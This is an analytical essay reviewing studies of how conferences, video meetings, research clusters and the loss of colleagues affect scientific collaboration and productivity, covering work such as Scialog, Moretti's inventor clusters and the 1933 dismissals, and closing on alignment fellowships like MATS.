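A five-day residential event is closer to a retreat than to a poster session or a mentoring workshop. Hawk, Murphy and colleagues (2023), in *A randomized controlled trial of a team science intervention to enhance collaboration*, tested one called an Innovation Lab on early-career scholars from a network of American medical research centres. They recruited two cohorts and looked at readiness to collaborate and actual collaboration. They conclude in the abstract that the network still needs systematic research "to identify efficacious strategies". This suggests that the event was not a clear success, and that five days together do not reliably produce collaboration even when that is the purpose of the event.

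A trial at the University of Florida used money instead of a meeting, but its design could solve the displacement problem. In *Using social network analysis to design and evaluate CTSA pilot programs*, Okraku, Leone Sciabolazza and colleagues (2018) mapped who had published or won grants together and divided the researchers into communities. They paired similar communities and chose one from each pair at random. In each chosen community, they offered an incentive to two people who had not recently worked together. Because the trial assigns whole communities, researchers can compare each community's total output, which reflects the loss of any papers that the new partners gave up writing with its other members. *Connecting the dots*, a later paper on the programme, describes how it worked in practice and leaves its effects to be evaluated in future.

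Conference organisers can also assign people to small discussions and record which teams form. *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation* (2026) analyses the Scialog series, where organisers did this.

### What the comparison groups received

Randomised trials show the cause of a difference more clearly than studies that rely on a storm or a new airline route. The Harvard rooms differed only in who was in them, and the women who won the CeMENT draw had records much like those of the women who lost. But the measured effect still depends on what the comparison group received instead.

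At Harvard, people in different rooms had the booklet, could email anyone in it, and could meet during the break. Most of them also worked within a few miles of each other, and Boudreau and colleagues noted in 2012 that no two had offices more than a cab ride apart. We may therefore learn little from the trial about conferences that bring together people from different cities. For people who rarely see each other, one evening could matter more because it is their only chance to meet, or less because working together afterwards is harder.

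None of these trials compared meeting in person with meeting by video. The same randomly chosen groups could have viewed the same posters online, and senior economists could have discussed papers with junior ones by video. If the online versions had worked equally well, the benefit would have come from organised conversation and advice, which participants could have had without travelling. A trial could test this directly, but it would need a very large number of pairs to detect an effect on outcomes as rare as joint applications.

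## Comparisons of video meetings with meetings in person

The pandemic moved conferences online in 2020, which provided a rough version of the missing comparison between video meetings and meetings in person. One of these conferences was Scialog, an American series whose organisers keep unusually detailed records of who talked to whom. *Face-to-face or face-to-screen* (2024) compares five Scialogs held online with four held in person. The nine meetings had more than 12,000 possible pairs of collaborators in total. The paper also covers three large physics conferences with more than 250,000 possible pairs.

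### How a Scialog forms teams

*Catalyzing collaborations* (Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues, 2021) describes Scialogs, three-day meetings that the Research Corporation for Science Advancement, a non-profit funder, runs to start new collaborations. About 50 early-career scientists, called fellows, attend with about 10 senior ones. Beforehand, everyone reports how well they know each of the others. An algorithm then assigns them to discussions of about ten people and to small groups of three or four, mixing disciplines and methods and keeping existing contacts apart. At the end, the fellows form their own teams of two to four and write grant proposals. The corporation funds 5 to 8 of the 20 to 35 proposals it receives.

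At four in-person Scialogs between 2015 and 2018, 3.5 to 6.3 per cent of pairs applied together, more than ten times the 0.28 per cent for pairs who shared a room at Harvard. The highest figure assumes 1,170 possible pairs, although 60 fellows make 1,770. The organisers barred some pairs who had already worked together, which may explain the difference, but if 1,170 is an error, the rate was 4.2 per cent.

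Much of that gap probably comes from the rules. Fellows attend to apply for funding, and they can apply only in teams. *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation* reports network statistics which imply that at three of the four meetings about nine fellows in ten joined at least one proposal, and that those who joined any averaged 1.3 to 1.6 proposals each. With so many fellows taking part, the number of teams cannot rise or fall much, whether they meet in person or by video.

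### Assigned conversations and the choice of partner

Zajdela and colleagues measured contact as the length of a session divided by the number of people in it, so thirty minutes in a group of three counts as ten minutes. Pairs who applied together had 63 per cent more of this contact than pairs who didn't.

The organisers might have put people together because they looked like promising partners. To check, the researchers took one conference and generated 2,500 other schedules that the algorithm rated about as highly as the real one. If assigned contact made no difference, the pairs who teamed up should have had about as much contact under the other schedules as under the real one. They would have had less under more than 99 per cent of the alternatives, and the only exceptions used exactly the same small groups as the real schedule.

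This is good evidence that small groups influence who works with whom, though weaker than the reported significance level of one in 100,000 implies. The 2,500 schedules combine just 50 plans for the small groups with 50 for the larger discussions. Since only the small groups seem to have mattered, the result is closer to one plan ranking first out of 50.

The effect is large. Among pairs who had not known each other, about 13 per cent of those who shared a small group applied together, compared with under 2 per cent of those who could have shared one under another schedule but did not.

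Later work on groups of three found a similar pattern. Of about 114,000 possible trios at the four meetings, 52 submitted a joint proposal. Thirty minutes together as a group of three was associated with 22 times the odds of a joint proposal. For a trio with no other contact, that is the difference between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 900. When only two of the three had met, the same amount of contact was associated with 2.4 times the odds. This second analysis is correlational and does not include the check against other schedules.

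Nearly all of this could be displacement, since the small groups may only affect who joins whom on proposals that the fellows would have written anyway. Zajdela and colleagues also found that pairs with more contact were no more likely to win funding, so the reviewers apparently did not think their projects were better. The number of grants depends on the funder's budget in any case.

Zajdela and colleagues also built a model of how contact turns into collaboration. In its simplest form, the probability P that a pair will team up changes over time as follows:

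rate of change of P = S × (I/Imax) × (1 − P) − W × P × (1 − I/Imax)

I is the intensity of contact at that moment and Imax is its highest possible value. While two people talk intensively, the first term raises P towards 1 at a speed set by S. When they stop, the second term lowers it towards 0 at a speed set by W. The researchers' preferred version adds memory, so that once contact has been strong enough for long enough, P settles at a higher level and stays there after the conversation ends.

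The version of the model with memory fitted better than seven alternatives, both in person and online. If this result held over years, it would support the search-cost account, in which a single good meeting is enough. But the outcome measured is a proposal written at the end of the same three-day conference, so the data can only show whether people remember each other for a day or two.

### The same meetings online

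Online Scialogs were "just as effective — if not more effective" than those held in person, according to Northwestern University's *Are conferences worth the time and money?* (2022), although Zajdela had expected video to work less well. Pairs who teamed up had more assigned contact than other pairs, 1.6 times as much in person and twice as much online. The later comparison likewise found that assigned contact mattered more online and informal contact more in person.

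These ratios do not show which format produces more collaboration. Suppose 40 pairs team up at an in-person meeting, 20 after sharing a small group and 20 after talking at dinner. Online, without the dinner, the people who would have met there might find partners in their small groups, so that 40 pairs still form, or they might find none, leaving 20 pairs. Assigned contact would be a better predictor of collaboration online in both cases, even though half as many pairs form in the second. Zajdela's explanation, that the assigned sessions were the only place to meet anyone online, is consistent with both outcomes.

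People who attended in person got to know a larger share of the other participants than people who attended online, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Study Reveals Why In-Person Conferences Still Matter in a Virtual World* (2025). Online meetings give organisers more control over who meets. Zajdela told Advanced Science News (*Computer model determines how conferences can be primed for collaboration*, 2022) that people tend to choose company like themselves at meals and coffee breaks, so an organiser who wants unusual combinations of people may prefer fewer breaks.

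The comparison is limited because the 12,000 pairs attended only nine meetings, on different topics. Even among the in-person meetings, the share of pairs who applied together varied from 3.5 to at least 4.6 per cent, so a moderate difference between the formats would be hard to tell from ordinary variation.

Besides moving meetings online, the pandemic kept some scientists out of their laboratories, which may have given them more time to write proposals. Scialog series also run for several years and most participants return, so some people who met by video may have already got to know each other in person. If so, the results of the online meetings depended partly on the earlier in-person ones.

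The physics conferences are closer than Scialog to what most researchers attend, since they don't offer grants to people who pair up. The data on them cover people who spoke in sessions at the American Physical Society's March Meeting and what they later published, while Scialog fellows write proposals due at the end of the week. Because a proposal is much easier to produce than a joint paper, it is hard to learn about the effect of a meeting's size by comparing the two groups.

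### Who comes, and what they miss

Online conferences attract different people from those who attend in person. PLDI, a leading conference on programming languages, moved online in June 2020. In a survey of attendees reported in *A report on the first virtual PLDI conference* (2020), 292 of 469 respondents had never been to PLDI before. Most respondents found the online options for socialising worse than those at a physical conference.

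The newcomers matter for the comparison because less established authors lost the most when the 2012 political science meeting was cancelled. An online meeting could help each attendee less than a meeting in person would and still help more in total, if the people it adds are those who stand to gain the most. It could also look worse in a survey than it is, because many online attendees have no contacts in the field yet.

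After 2021, researchers could often choose their format, so comparisons of the two are subject to selection bias. In a summer 2024 survey described by IAGA (2025), an association of geophysicists, people planning to attend their next conference online expected to do less networking than those planning to go in person. The two groups' other expectations hardly differed. Someone who mainly wants to hear the talks has less reason to travel, so online attendees would make fewer contacts even if both formats worked equally well for networking.

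*MEEhubs2024* reports on a microbiology conference where people either gathered at local venues or joined from home. Those at home reported fewer scientific discussions and less recognition, and some felt like second-class participants. But some people at the local venues said they already knew many of the others, and regional gatherings save travel partly by bringing together people who could have met anyway.

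One physicist interviewed for *Scientific conferences, socialization, and the Covid-19 pandemic* said that arranging a collaboration at a conference takes ten minutes of talking to a few people, because their reactions show at once how committed they are, while an enthusiastic reply by email may mean nothing. Another described a paper with many authors that had dragged on for months until a heated discussion in person resolved many of the problems.

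In both examples, people already knew whom to talk to, so the examples concern the difficulty of working together more than the difficulty of finding the right people. They also compare an in-person meeting with email. A video call might have settled the paper just as well, if someone had been able to get all its authors to attend.

### Random assignment to video or a shared room

Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav, behavioural researchers at business schools, randomly assigned people to work in person or by video, though the task was brainstorming rather than research. Their study appeared in *Nature* in 2022. In the laboratory part, which began before the pandemic, more than 600 people worked in pairs for five minutes (Axios, *The cost of Zoom*, 2022).

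The second part took place at a telecommunications company. According to SHRM, an association for human-resources managers, 1,490 engineers in Finland, Hungary, India, Israel and Portugal worked in random pairs for about an hour. Each pair thought of new products, either in the same room or over video, and then chose one idea to submit to the company as a possible future product.

*Virtual Meetings Stymie Creative Teamwork* (Route Fifty, 2022) reports that engineers in the same room had about 15 per cent more ideas than those on video, and implies a similar gap in the laboratory. SHRM instead reports that people on video had 20 per cent fewer ideas, which is equivalent to 25 per cent more in person. Ideas from pairs in the same room also differed more from one another than ideas from pairs on video, which tended to share a theme.

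Nature Asia reports that pairs meeting by video were no less effective at selecting an idea to pursue than pairs meeting in person, and Axios mentions preliminary signs that the video pairs may have been better at it.

Brucks told SHRM that the best idea from pairs in the same room was better than the best idea from pairs on video. But the company received only the ideas that pairs chose to submit, and Scientific American reports that pairs in the same room submitted ideas no better than those from pairs on video. The company therefore did not benefit from the extra creativity in this study. Both results can be true if people often fail to pick their best idea.

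People probably have fewer ideas on video calls because they stare at the screen. In the laboratory, those who looked around the room more had more ideas. However, the researchers did not assign people to look around, and those who did so may simply have been more engaged. In comments reported by Medical Xpress (2022), Brucks suggests turning the camera off while generating ideas, which could be enough if a narrow field of view is the whole problem.

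The researchers excluded a sixth group of engineers, in Poland, who met in a hotel conference room and largely ignored the instructions, distracted in part by the coffee and cookies. Excluding this site does not bias the comparison within the other five, provided each had both in-person and video pairs. The Polish group's behavior does suggest that people who meet in person do not always work on the task.

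According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, Brucks also argues that practice with video calls will probably not remove the effect, since it appeared among engineers doing realistic work as well as in the laboratory. That evidence is only indirect, and repeating the experiment with people who have worked remotely for years would be a better test.

Because the researchers chose the pairs, the experiment tests only whether meeting in person improves the quality of the conversation. It doesn't test whether two people would have met, trusted each other or kept working together for the year or more that a research project takes.

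### Distant teams and disruptive papers

Publication records cover whole projects, but studies based on them have much weaker control over selection. In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, Lin, Frey and Wu (2022) analysed 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents. They call a team on-site if all its members were in the same city and remote otherwise.

Their main outcome is a disruption score. It depends on whether later researchers who cite a paper also cite the older work on which it was based. If they cite the paper alone, it has apparently replaced what came before. If they cite both, it has extended it. The usual formula is:

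D = (papers citing only the new paper − papers citing both) ÷ (all papers citing the new paper, its references or both)

Suppose 20 later papers cite a new paper, work in its reference list, or both. Six cite only the new paper, 4 cite both, and 10 cite only the older work, so D is (6 − 4) ÷ 20 = 0.1. D runs from −1 to 1. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, while the 2001 paper on the human genome scores −0.017.

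Lin and colleagues count any paper with a score above zero as disruptive. By this measure, 28 per cent of papers by teams in one city were disruptive, compared with 22 per cent of papers by teams whose members were more than 600 kilometres apart. For patents, the figures were 67 and 55 per cent.

Most of that difference comes from who works at a distance and what they work on. When Lin and colleagues allowed for field, period, team size, experience and similar factors, and compared each author's papers with that author's other papers, the figures for papers became 20.4 and 19.5 per cent. The gap fell from 6 percentage points to 0.9, or about one disruptive paper for every 110 papers published. With millions of papers, even a gap this small is far too large to be due to chance, but it could easily come from other differences between local and distant projects.

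The measure also has problems. More than a quarter of papers by on-site teams meet its standard, which is far below what most people would call a breakthrough. The score also depends on how many references a paper lists. Suppose that a later paper citing the new one has a 2 per cent chance of also citing any given item in the new paper's reference list. If the new paper has 20 references, 67 per cent of the later papers will cite it without citing any of them (0.98 to the power of 20), so its score is positive. With 40 references, only 45 per cent will, and the score is negative, even though the two papers are equally original. Lin and colleagues do not list the number of references among their controls. They did find a similar pattern when they looked instead for papers that introduced new scientific terms, a measure that does not depend on the number of references.

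In the same data, however, papers received more citations in their first five years the further apart their authors were. Lin and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that disruption and citations measure different things. A funder would therefore reach opposite conclusions about distant teams depending on which measure it preferred.

### What people do in distant teams

Lin and colleagues also examined which tasks each author did, using the contribution statements in nearly 90,000 papers from four journals. The table shows how often the same scientists contributed to each task in the two kinds of team.

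| Task | On-site team | Remote team | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceiving the research | 63% | 51% | −12 |
| Writing the paper | 60% | 49% | −11 |
| Analysing data | 58% | 50% | −8 |
| Performing experiments | 42% | 43% | +1 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that people find it hard to develop ideas together at a distance, because early ideas are difficult to put into words. The table only partly supports this, since writing fell almost as much as conceiving, even though co-authors in different cities can easily share a draft. A simpler reading is that scientists generally contribute less to distant projects, except for the experiments.

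Many distant partners may join a project to supply something specific, such as a rare instrument or a set of samples. A group that needs such a resource has usually decided on its question before it contacts the person who has it. The chemists who responded to cheap flights seem to have collaborated partly for this reason. Comparing the same scientist's work in distant and local teams does not remove this difference, because the two projects still began differently.

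The results on junior researchers give more reason to worry about remote work. In on-site teams, the chance that two authors conceived the research together was about 34 per cent, regardless of the gap in their citations. In remote teams, it fell from 33 per cent for authors with equal citations to 23 per cent for those with the largest gap. Doctoral students may explain part of this difference, because they normally work in the same place as their supervisors and develop projects with them. Even so, the difference is consistent with the Harvard finding that citations varied only with the distance between first and last authors.

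Lin and colleagues' study also provides little direct evidence about video meetings, because it compares long-term co-location with every other arrangement, including teams that met in person several times a year. Most of the papers in its sample are older than routine video calls.

### Research before, during and after the pandemic

If distance harms research mainly by preventing people from meeting, the harm should have been visible during the pandemic. In *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact*, Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2025) looked for it in 1.6 million preprints, papers posted online before a journal publishes them. Preprints appear soon after the work is done, so they date a collaboration more accurately than journal articles do.

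The share of collaborations between different institutions had been falling since 2015, but it rose from 2021 until the data end in 2023. The average distance between co-authors, which had been growing slowly for years, rose sharply at the same time. Excluding papers about Covid-19 made little difference.

By contrast, the average number of citations that a preprint received in its first year grew until 2020 and then declined. Venturini and colleagues suggest that the loss of spontaneous meetings damaged the quality of research.

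There is little evidence that the loss of in-person meetings caused the decline. The pandemic affected everyone, so there is no comparison group, and anything else that changed after 2020 could be the cause. The timing also fits this explanation poorly. Preprints from 2020, when people met least, generally had more citations than those from earlier periods whose authors were equally far apart, and the decline came as offices and conferences were reopening. Research takes time, so the papers of 2022 could have suffered from conversations missed in 2020, but the length of any such delay is unknown, and almost any pattern would fit.

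Delays in recording citations may also have contributed to the decline. The citation records date from December 2024, and databases often take months to add new papers, which would lower the counts for the most recent preprints. Venturini and colleagues found a similar decline when they counted citations over two years, but that measure relies on even later records.

The shift towards distant co-authors is more convincing than the fall in quality, since it reversed an earlier trend in collaborations between institutions. It suggests that habits acquired during lockdown made it easier to work at a distance, much as cheaper flights did for the chemists. If so, video can sometimes substitute for travel. As with the flights, one kind of collaboration increased while another decreased. Here, the share of work done within a single institution fell.

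### Why the results differ

Scialogs lost little when they moved online, yet brainstorming pairs did worse on video and distant teams play less part in conceiving research. One reason for the difference is that Scialog's organisers schedule introductions by assigning participants to groups. In the four in-person Scialogs with published network data, the average participant shared at least one assigned group with 40 to 47 of the others, out of about 50 to 65 people, so few people were left to meet at meals and coffee breaks. Most conferences and shared offices have no such schedule, so moving them online removes the chance encounters through which people mainly meet.

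Moving meetings to video seems to reduce occasional contacts most. Venturini and colleagues cite earlier research in universities and companies that found a decline in such ties during lockdowns. This fits the finding that people at in-person Scialogs got to know more of the other participants than people at virtual ones did. Some of those acquaintances might lead to collaborations years later, which a count of proposals at the end of the meeting would miss.

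The stage of the work is another possible reason. Brucks and Levav found that video made it harder to generate ideas but not to choose between them, and Lin and colleagues see the same divide between conceiving research and carrying it out. That would favour meeting at the start of a project and working remotely afterwards, as Torre's argument for short visits also implies. But the divide is probably less clean, since writing fell almost as much as conceiving in distant teams, and the physicists had already been working on their stalled paper for months when they needed to meet in person.

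The studies also compare meeting in person with different alternatives. The alternative was a well-organised hour on video for Brucks and Levav, a long chain of emails for the physicists, and whatever distant co-authors happened to do for Lin and colleagues. The measured advantage of meeting in person was smallest where the remote alternative was well organised. In the randomised trial, there was no difference in the ideas that pairs submitted, and Scialogs, which had assigned groups and a deadline, seemed to work about as well online. Some of the benefit that researchers credit to being in the same room may therefore come from setting aside time with the right people and nothing else to do.

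## Studies of research clusters and of colleagues gained or lost

A well-planned meeting can give researchers a few days with the right people. A hub costs far more, and the argument for funding one is that people do more or better work of their own when they live among others in their field for years. To test this, economists have to measure each person's total output, which the largest such study does by counting patents.

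### Inventors in large technology clusters

American inventors are concentrated in a few expensive cities. In 2007 the San Francisco Bay Area had 26 per cent of the country's computer science inventors, and the top ten cities had about 70 per cent. In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, Moretti (2019) asked whether inventors benefit from this concentration.

A cluster in Moretti's study is everyone who patents in one of five broad fields in one city in one year, and its size is its share of the country's inventors in that field. The sample contains 109,846 people, the top tenth of inventors by number of patents between 1971 and 2007. Moretti splits each patent equally among its inventors, so joining a larger team does not inflate anyone's count. The estimate comes from a regression of this form:

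log patents (i, t) = α × log cluster size (i, t) + effects for the person, employer, field, city and year

The estimated elasticity, α, is 0.066. Inventors therefore produce 4.7 per cent more patents (95 per cent interval 2.7 to 6.7) when their cluster is twice as large, since 2 to the power of 0.066 is 1.047. Many clusters differ in size by far more than a factor of two. The Bay Area had about 865 times as many computer science inventors as Gainesville, Florida, the median city. If the same elasticity applied, an inventor who moved from Gainesville to the Bay Area would produce 56 per cent more patents.

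If large clusters cause this difference, concentration also raises the national total. Suppose one city has 900 inventors and another has 100, and each person's output is proportional to cluster size to the power of 0.066. Moving people until each city has 500 lowers total output by 2.5 per cent, because the 900 lose more in total than the 100 gain. Moretti calculates that equalising cluster sizes across all American cities in every field would lower output by 11 per cent. This would be an effect on the fifth rung of the ladder, the output of a whole field, but both figures are calculated from the elasticity and are only as reliable as that estimate.

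The fixed effect for each person controls for lasting differences in talent, but not for when people move. A Silicon Valley company may hire someone just as several years of work are about to produce patents, and those patents would look like a benefit of the move.

### Kodak's decline in Rochester

Moretti therefore looked for a cluster that changed size for reasons its inventors did not control. In 1996 Kodak, the camera-film company, employed half of the inventors in Rochester, New York. Digital photography then destroyed the market for film. The number of Kodak inventors in the city fell from 1,254 in 1997 to 204 in 2007, and the whole cluster shrank by about half.

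The comparison covers inventors who worked neither for Kodak nor in photography. Between 1996 and 2007, the output of those who started in Rochester fell by about 19 per cent relative to inventors elsewhere, with an interval from 5 to 30 per cent. (Moretti gives 20.6 per cent, which is a difference in logarithms treated as a percentage.) Their average output had been roughly flat before 1996.

This is better evidence than the main regression, because the collapse of film had little to do with how promising the other inventors were. But the fall is suspiciously large. An elasticity of 0.066 implies that halving a cluster lowers output by only about 4 per cent, so something besides cluster size probably hurt Rochester. For example, companies that sold to Kodak had lost a customer. When Moretti compared everyone who patented in the city in each year, instead of following the same people, the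 fall was 7 to 10 per cent. Rochester is also only a single case, like the hurricane.

### Errors in the main estimates

Moretti ran two further tests meant to rule out selection in the full sample. Wiebe (2026), in a comment with the same title as Moretti's study, found mistakes in both.

The first test followed inventors for five years before and after they changed cities. Moretti reported that their output rose after the move and had not been rising before it. Wiebe points out that the regression did not use the change in cluster size from each move. A corrected version shows no effect. That could mean that clusters do not help, or that the data contain many false moves, which would hide a real gain. The records place Fremont, California, in three areas, so an inventor who never left the town could seem to have moved.

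The second test used an instrument that predicted changes in a cluster from its companies' hiring in other cities. The code was supposed to calculate each city's change from one year to the next, but because nobody had sorted the data by city, it sometimes subtracted one city's figure from another's. With the error fixed, the estimate is no longer statistically significant.

In an appendix, Wiebe also overturns the finding that larger clusters produce better patents. Moretti had added 0.00001 to each citation count before taking logarithms, because zero has no logarithm. Adding such a small number makes the step from zero citations to one count far more than the step from one to two, so the result depends mostly on whether a patent was cited at all. A method that treats the two steps alike shows fewer citations per patent in larger clusters. In comparable regressions, the elasticity is 0.12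 for the number of patents and 0.08 for the number weighted by citations.

The association also holds only for the most prolific 10 per cent of inventors. Among the rest, the elasticity is −0.035, so those in larger clusters patent slightly less. Wiebe suggests that they may be crowded out.

Some of the corrections strengthen the case for concentration. The corrected elasticity is much higher in the largest quarter of clusters (0.14) than in the smallest (0.02). These figures imply that spreading the top inventors evenly would reduce their patents by about 24 per cent, again assuming that cluster size is the cause.

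Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, had hired Wiebe to extend Moretti's study because the study was the main evidence on technology clusters behind its grants for housing policy. In a blog post, *Moretti replication published in AER*, Wiebe advises readers "don't update too much on this paper". None of the ten problems in the post is specific to Rochester, so the Rochester comparison is now the strongest part of Moretti's study.

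### Scientists dismissed in Nazi Germany

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most university professors. Within two years, German universities had lost about 14 per cent of their physicists, 13 per cent of their chemists and 18 per cent of their mathematicians. Those dismissed were often the best in their fields. Göttingen lost 11 mathematicians, while some departments lost nobody. Most of the posts stayed empty for years.

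Waldinger (2009), in *Peer Effects in Science*, used the dismissals to ask how much the scientists who stayed had depended on their colleagues. The data cover every physicist, chemist and mathematician with the right to teach at Germany's 33 universities from 1925 to 1938. The regression for scientist i in department d and year t is:

papers (i, d, t) = β₁ × average quality of colleagues (d, t−1) + β₂ × number of colleagues (d, t−1) + effects for the person, department, year and age

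To avoid selection, Waldinger used the dismissals as an instrument, which limits the estimate to changes in colleagues that the law caused.

Neither the quality nor the number of colleagues made a detectable difference in any of the three subjects. The estimates are fairly precise. Physicists averaged about 0.5 papers a year in leading journals, and the results rule out a gain of more than 0.03 papers for each extra unit of colleague quality, on a scale based on the colleagues' own publications. Waldinger found the same when he looked only at scientists under 50, and when he counted only colleagues in the same speciality, such as theoretical physics.

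Most of the disruption in 1933 would have made the lost colleagues look more valuable than they were, because those who stayed had more teaching to do and less time for research. Taking over the laboratories of the people who left could have had the opposite effect, by raising the output of those who stayed. But mathematicians and theoretical physicists do not need laboratories, and their output did not fall either.

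By contrast, losing a co-author of average quality lowered a physicist's output by about 13 per cent and a chemist's by about 16.5 per cent. (Only one mathematician who stayed had lost a co-author.) Most of these co-authors already worked in other departments. Output fell only for people who had written with the lost partner in the previous four years, and it fell more when the partner was better. The drop was about the same when Waldinger divided the credit for each paper among its authors, so counting joint papers in full does not alone explain it.

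Strong colleagues in the same department therefore seem to have mattered little to an established professor unless they were also collaborators. If working in a strong department had led to valuable new collaborations, departments that lost their best people in 1933 should have fallen behind by 1938, but they did not.

However, the 13 per cent figure is a poor guide to how much a new co-author would help. Scientists had chosen these co-authors from everyone they knew, so someone they met at a workshop would probably be a worse match on average. Besides being separated from their co-authors, the dismissed scientists lost their posts and often had to leave the country, and writing with an exile may have been risky.

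### The sudden deaths of star scientists

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, found a similar loss in modern science. They studied 112 leading life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. After the deaths, the quality-adjusted output of the scientists' co-authors fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover.

A lasting fall in output counts against displacement, because if co-authors were easy to replace, the survivors would have found other partners within a few years and published as much as before. The surviving physicists in Germany did recover after some years, so the evidence is mixed. But both studies count everything a person publishes, and both suggest that a good collaborator increases a scientist's total output as well as changing the names on the papers.

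The loss was larger for co-authors whose research topics overlapped more with the star's, according to an MIT News report on an earlier version of the study, which covered 8,220 co-authors. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that a star's influence extends across a field of ideas and is less limited by physical distance or social ties. If the benefit had come mainly from sharing a building, nearby co-authors should have lost much more than distant ones.

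The study gives weaker evidence about the effect of distance than about the overall loss, because its design does not clearly separate the effect of working with a star from the effect of working in the same place. Co-authors who stay near a star may also differ from those who have left, for instance by being less independent. Everyone in the study had already worked with the star, so the deaths cannot show what the star did for neighbours who never became co-authors.

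### Elite economics departments

Kim, Morse and Zingales (2006) examined whether cheaper communication had reduced the value of having good colleagues nearby in economics and finance departments. According to Waldinger's summary, working among productive colleagues was associated with higher output in the 1970s and 1980s but lower output in the 1990s. Kim et al. suggested falling communication costs as the reason for the change.

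The German results do not fit this explanation well. Professors in the 1920s and 1930s had to write letters to colleagues elsewhere, so local colleagues should have been most valuable then, yet Waldinger found no benefit from them. Economics may differ from physics and chemistry. Selection could also explain the change. If the top departments became less able to attract the most promising people, their apparent advantage would have faded even if colleagues had never affected one another's work.

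### Inventors who relocate

*Benefiting Colleagues but not the City* (Zacchia, 2018) examined how other inventors' patenting changed when an inventor in the top 5 per cent moved to a new city, excluding patents that the mover worked on. The mover's collaborators in the new city patented more. Patenting by collaborators in the old city had been rising on the same trend, but began to fall about a year after the move. The gap between the two groups eventually reached about 0.16 patents per person per year. Other inventors in the new city had no detectable gain.

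This pattern fits the German one, except that living in the same city as a collaborator seemed to help these inventors. Selection is still possible, since a star may move to join the collaborators whose work is going best.

Zacchia also explains why it matters to funders whether a star researcher helps people outside their own connections. If a star helps only close colleagues, an employer can capture most of the benefit and will offer a salary that reflects it. A subsidy to attract the star then only moves the benefit from one city to another. It can raise the total benefit only if the star also helps people who work for other employers.

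Murata and Nakajima (2026), in *Marshall meets Bartik*, do find such a benefit. They used differences in state income tax to predict where top inventors would move, assuming that taxes in other states do not directly affect how much local inventors patent. Each additional arrival raised patenting in the area by 6 per cent, or about five patents a year in the average area, which produced 86. Among inventors who had neither worked with the newcomer nor shared an employer, the increase was 4 per cent.

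Those numbers cannot hold everywhere. One area received 81 top inventors in a single year, and at 6 per cent each they would have multiplied its patents more than a hundredfold. Another problem is that the outcome is the total number of patents in an area. Tax differences that attract top inventors may also attract other inventors, which would raise the total even if nobody became more productive. Zacchia's results give some reason to suspect this, because stars tended to move to cities where total patents, but not patents per inventor, were already growing a little faster.

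The effect on those left behind is equally disputed. Sharoni (2023), in *The Effect of Inventor Mobility on Network Productivity*, followed about 300,000 American inventors through patents and online professional profiles, which show where people lived even in years when they patented nothing. Nearly 50,000 of them moved. Their former co-inventors later filed about 9 per cent more patents than the co-inventors of similar people who stayed, and received almost 15 per cent more citations for them.

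Sharoni's explanation is that the mover connects former colleagues to people in the new city. The share of those left behind who had a collaborator there rose from 4 per cent before the move to nearly 20 per cent afterwards, or 11 per cent without counting the mover. Patents rose by 10 per cent among those who had no collaborator there before the move, and there was no clear change among those who already had one.

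The two studies of people left behind may disagree because Zacchia looked only at stars. Losing a star could do more harm than a new contact can offset, while losing an ordinary partner does less. Alternatively, companies may tend to recruit from teams that have just had a success, whose remaining members might have done well anyway. Sharoni tested for this and found that the pattern did not fit. If the bridge explanation is right, a field gains something when people leave its hub and keep in touch, even though their departure would look like a loss in a study of the hub alone.

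### The First World War and international science

Scientists can also lose contact with a whole country. The First World War separated researchers in the Allied countries from those in Germany and Austria, and a boycott kept German scientists out of many international meetings well into the 1920s. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, found that after 1914, scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad published less in top journals than those who had relied on leading research from home.

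The war interrupted the exchange of journals as well as visits and congresses, so the loss cannot be attributed to missed meetings. The missing journals are the simpler explanation, since a chemist who has not read a foreign laboratory's paper may spend a year repeating its work. A modern researcher who never attends a conference can still read almost everything that others publish, so the wartime losses greatly overstate what that researcher would miss.

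### How far patents resemble research papers

The evidence that a hub helps people who do not work together comes from the studies of Rochester and of tax-driven moves, both of which count patents. Companies filed 91.5 per cent of the patents in Moretti's data and universities only 4.1 per cent. A company has reason to keep its methods private until it files, so an inventor elsewhere in the city may learn about them only from someone who works there. Academic scientists usually want others to read their results. Living nearby could therefore help inventors more than it helps researchers who publish.

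A larger cluster may also help inventors in ways unrelated to conversation. Moretti notes that people may find jobs that suit them better where there are more employers. That would be a benefit of living in a hub that a shared office or a retreat would not reproduce.

Patents are an uneven measure of research. Moretti cites a survey in which companies in fields such as drugs and chemicals applied to patent more than two-thirds of their innovations, while those in food, textiles and metals applied to patent fewer than 15 per cent. Companies also file patents to use in lawsuits, and Wiebe suggests that this could explain why larger clusters produce more patents with fewer citations each. Researchers have incentives to publish weak papers too, but there is no reason to think that these vary with city size in the same way.

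The studies of the German dismissals and the star deaths are closer to academic research because they count papers. They support spending money to keep good collaborators working together, whether in one building or through visits and calls. They give little evidence that an established researcher benefits from simply being near good researchers. The study of relocated laboratories in Paris suggests that neighbours are more likely to become collaborators, so a hub could still help indirectly. However, there was no sign in the German departments that this raised output within five years.

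Doctoral students are the main exception. An early abstract of *Peer Effects in Science* reports that the quality of local faculty was "very important" for them but made no difference to professors, and suggests that young researchers depend on their department because they do not yet have an outside network. A later study by Waldinger, as Clarivate describes it, found that losing professors harmed universities far more than wartime bomb damage to their buildings did. This is consistent with the lack of an effect on the colleagues who stayed, because a university that loses its best professors loses their work and the training they would have given students.

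## What the alignment community's own records and surveys show

Junior researchers seem to depend more on the people around them than established ones do, and AI alignment has a lot of junior researchers. Many enter the field through fellowships that pair them with senior researchers for a few months, such as MATS, a 12-week program in Berkeley and London. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 people have taken part since late 2021, and 75 per cent of alumni now work in the field. MATS has also asked its alumni whom they met and what they gained.

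### The size and geography of the field

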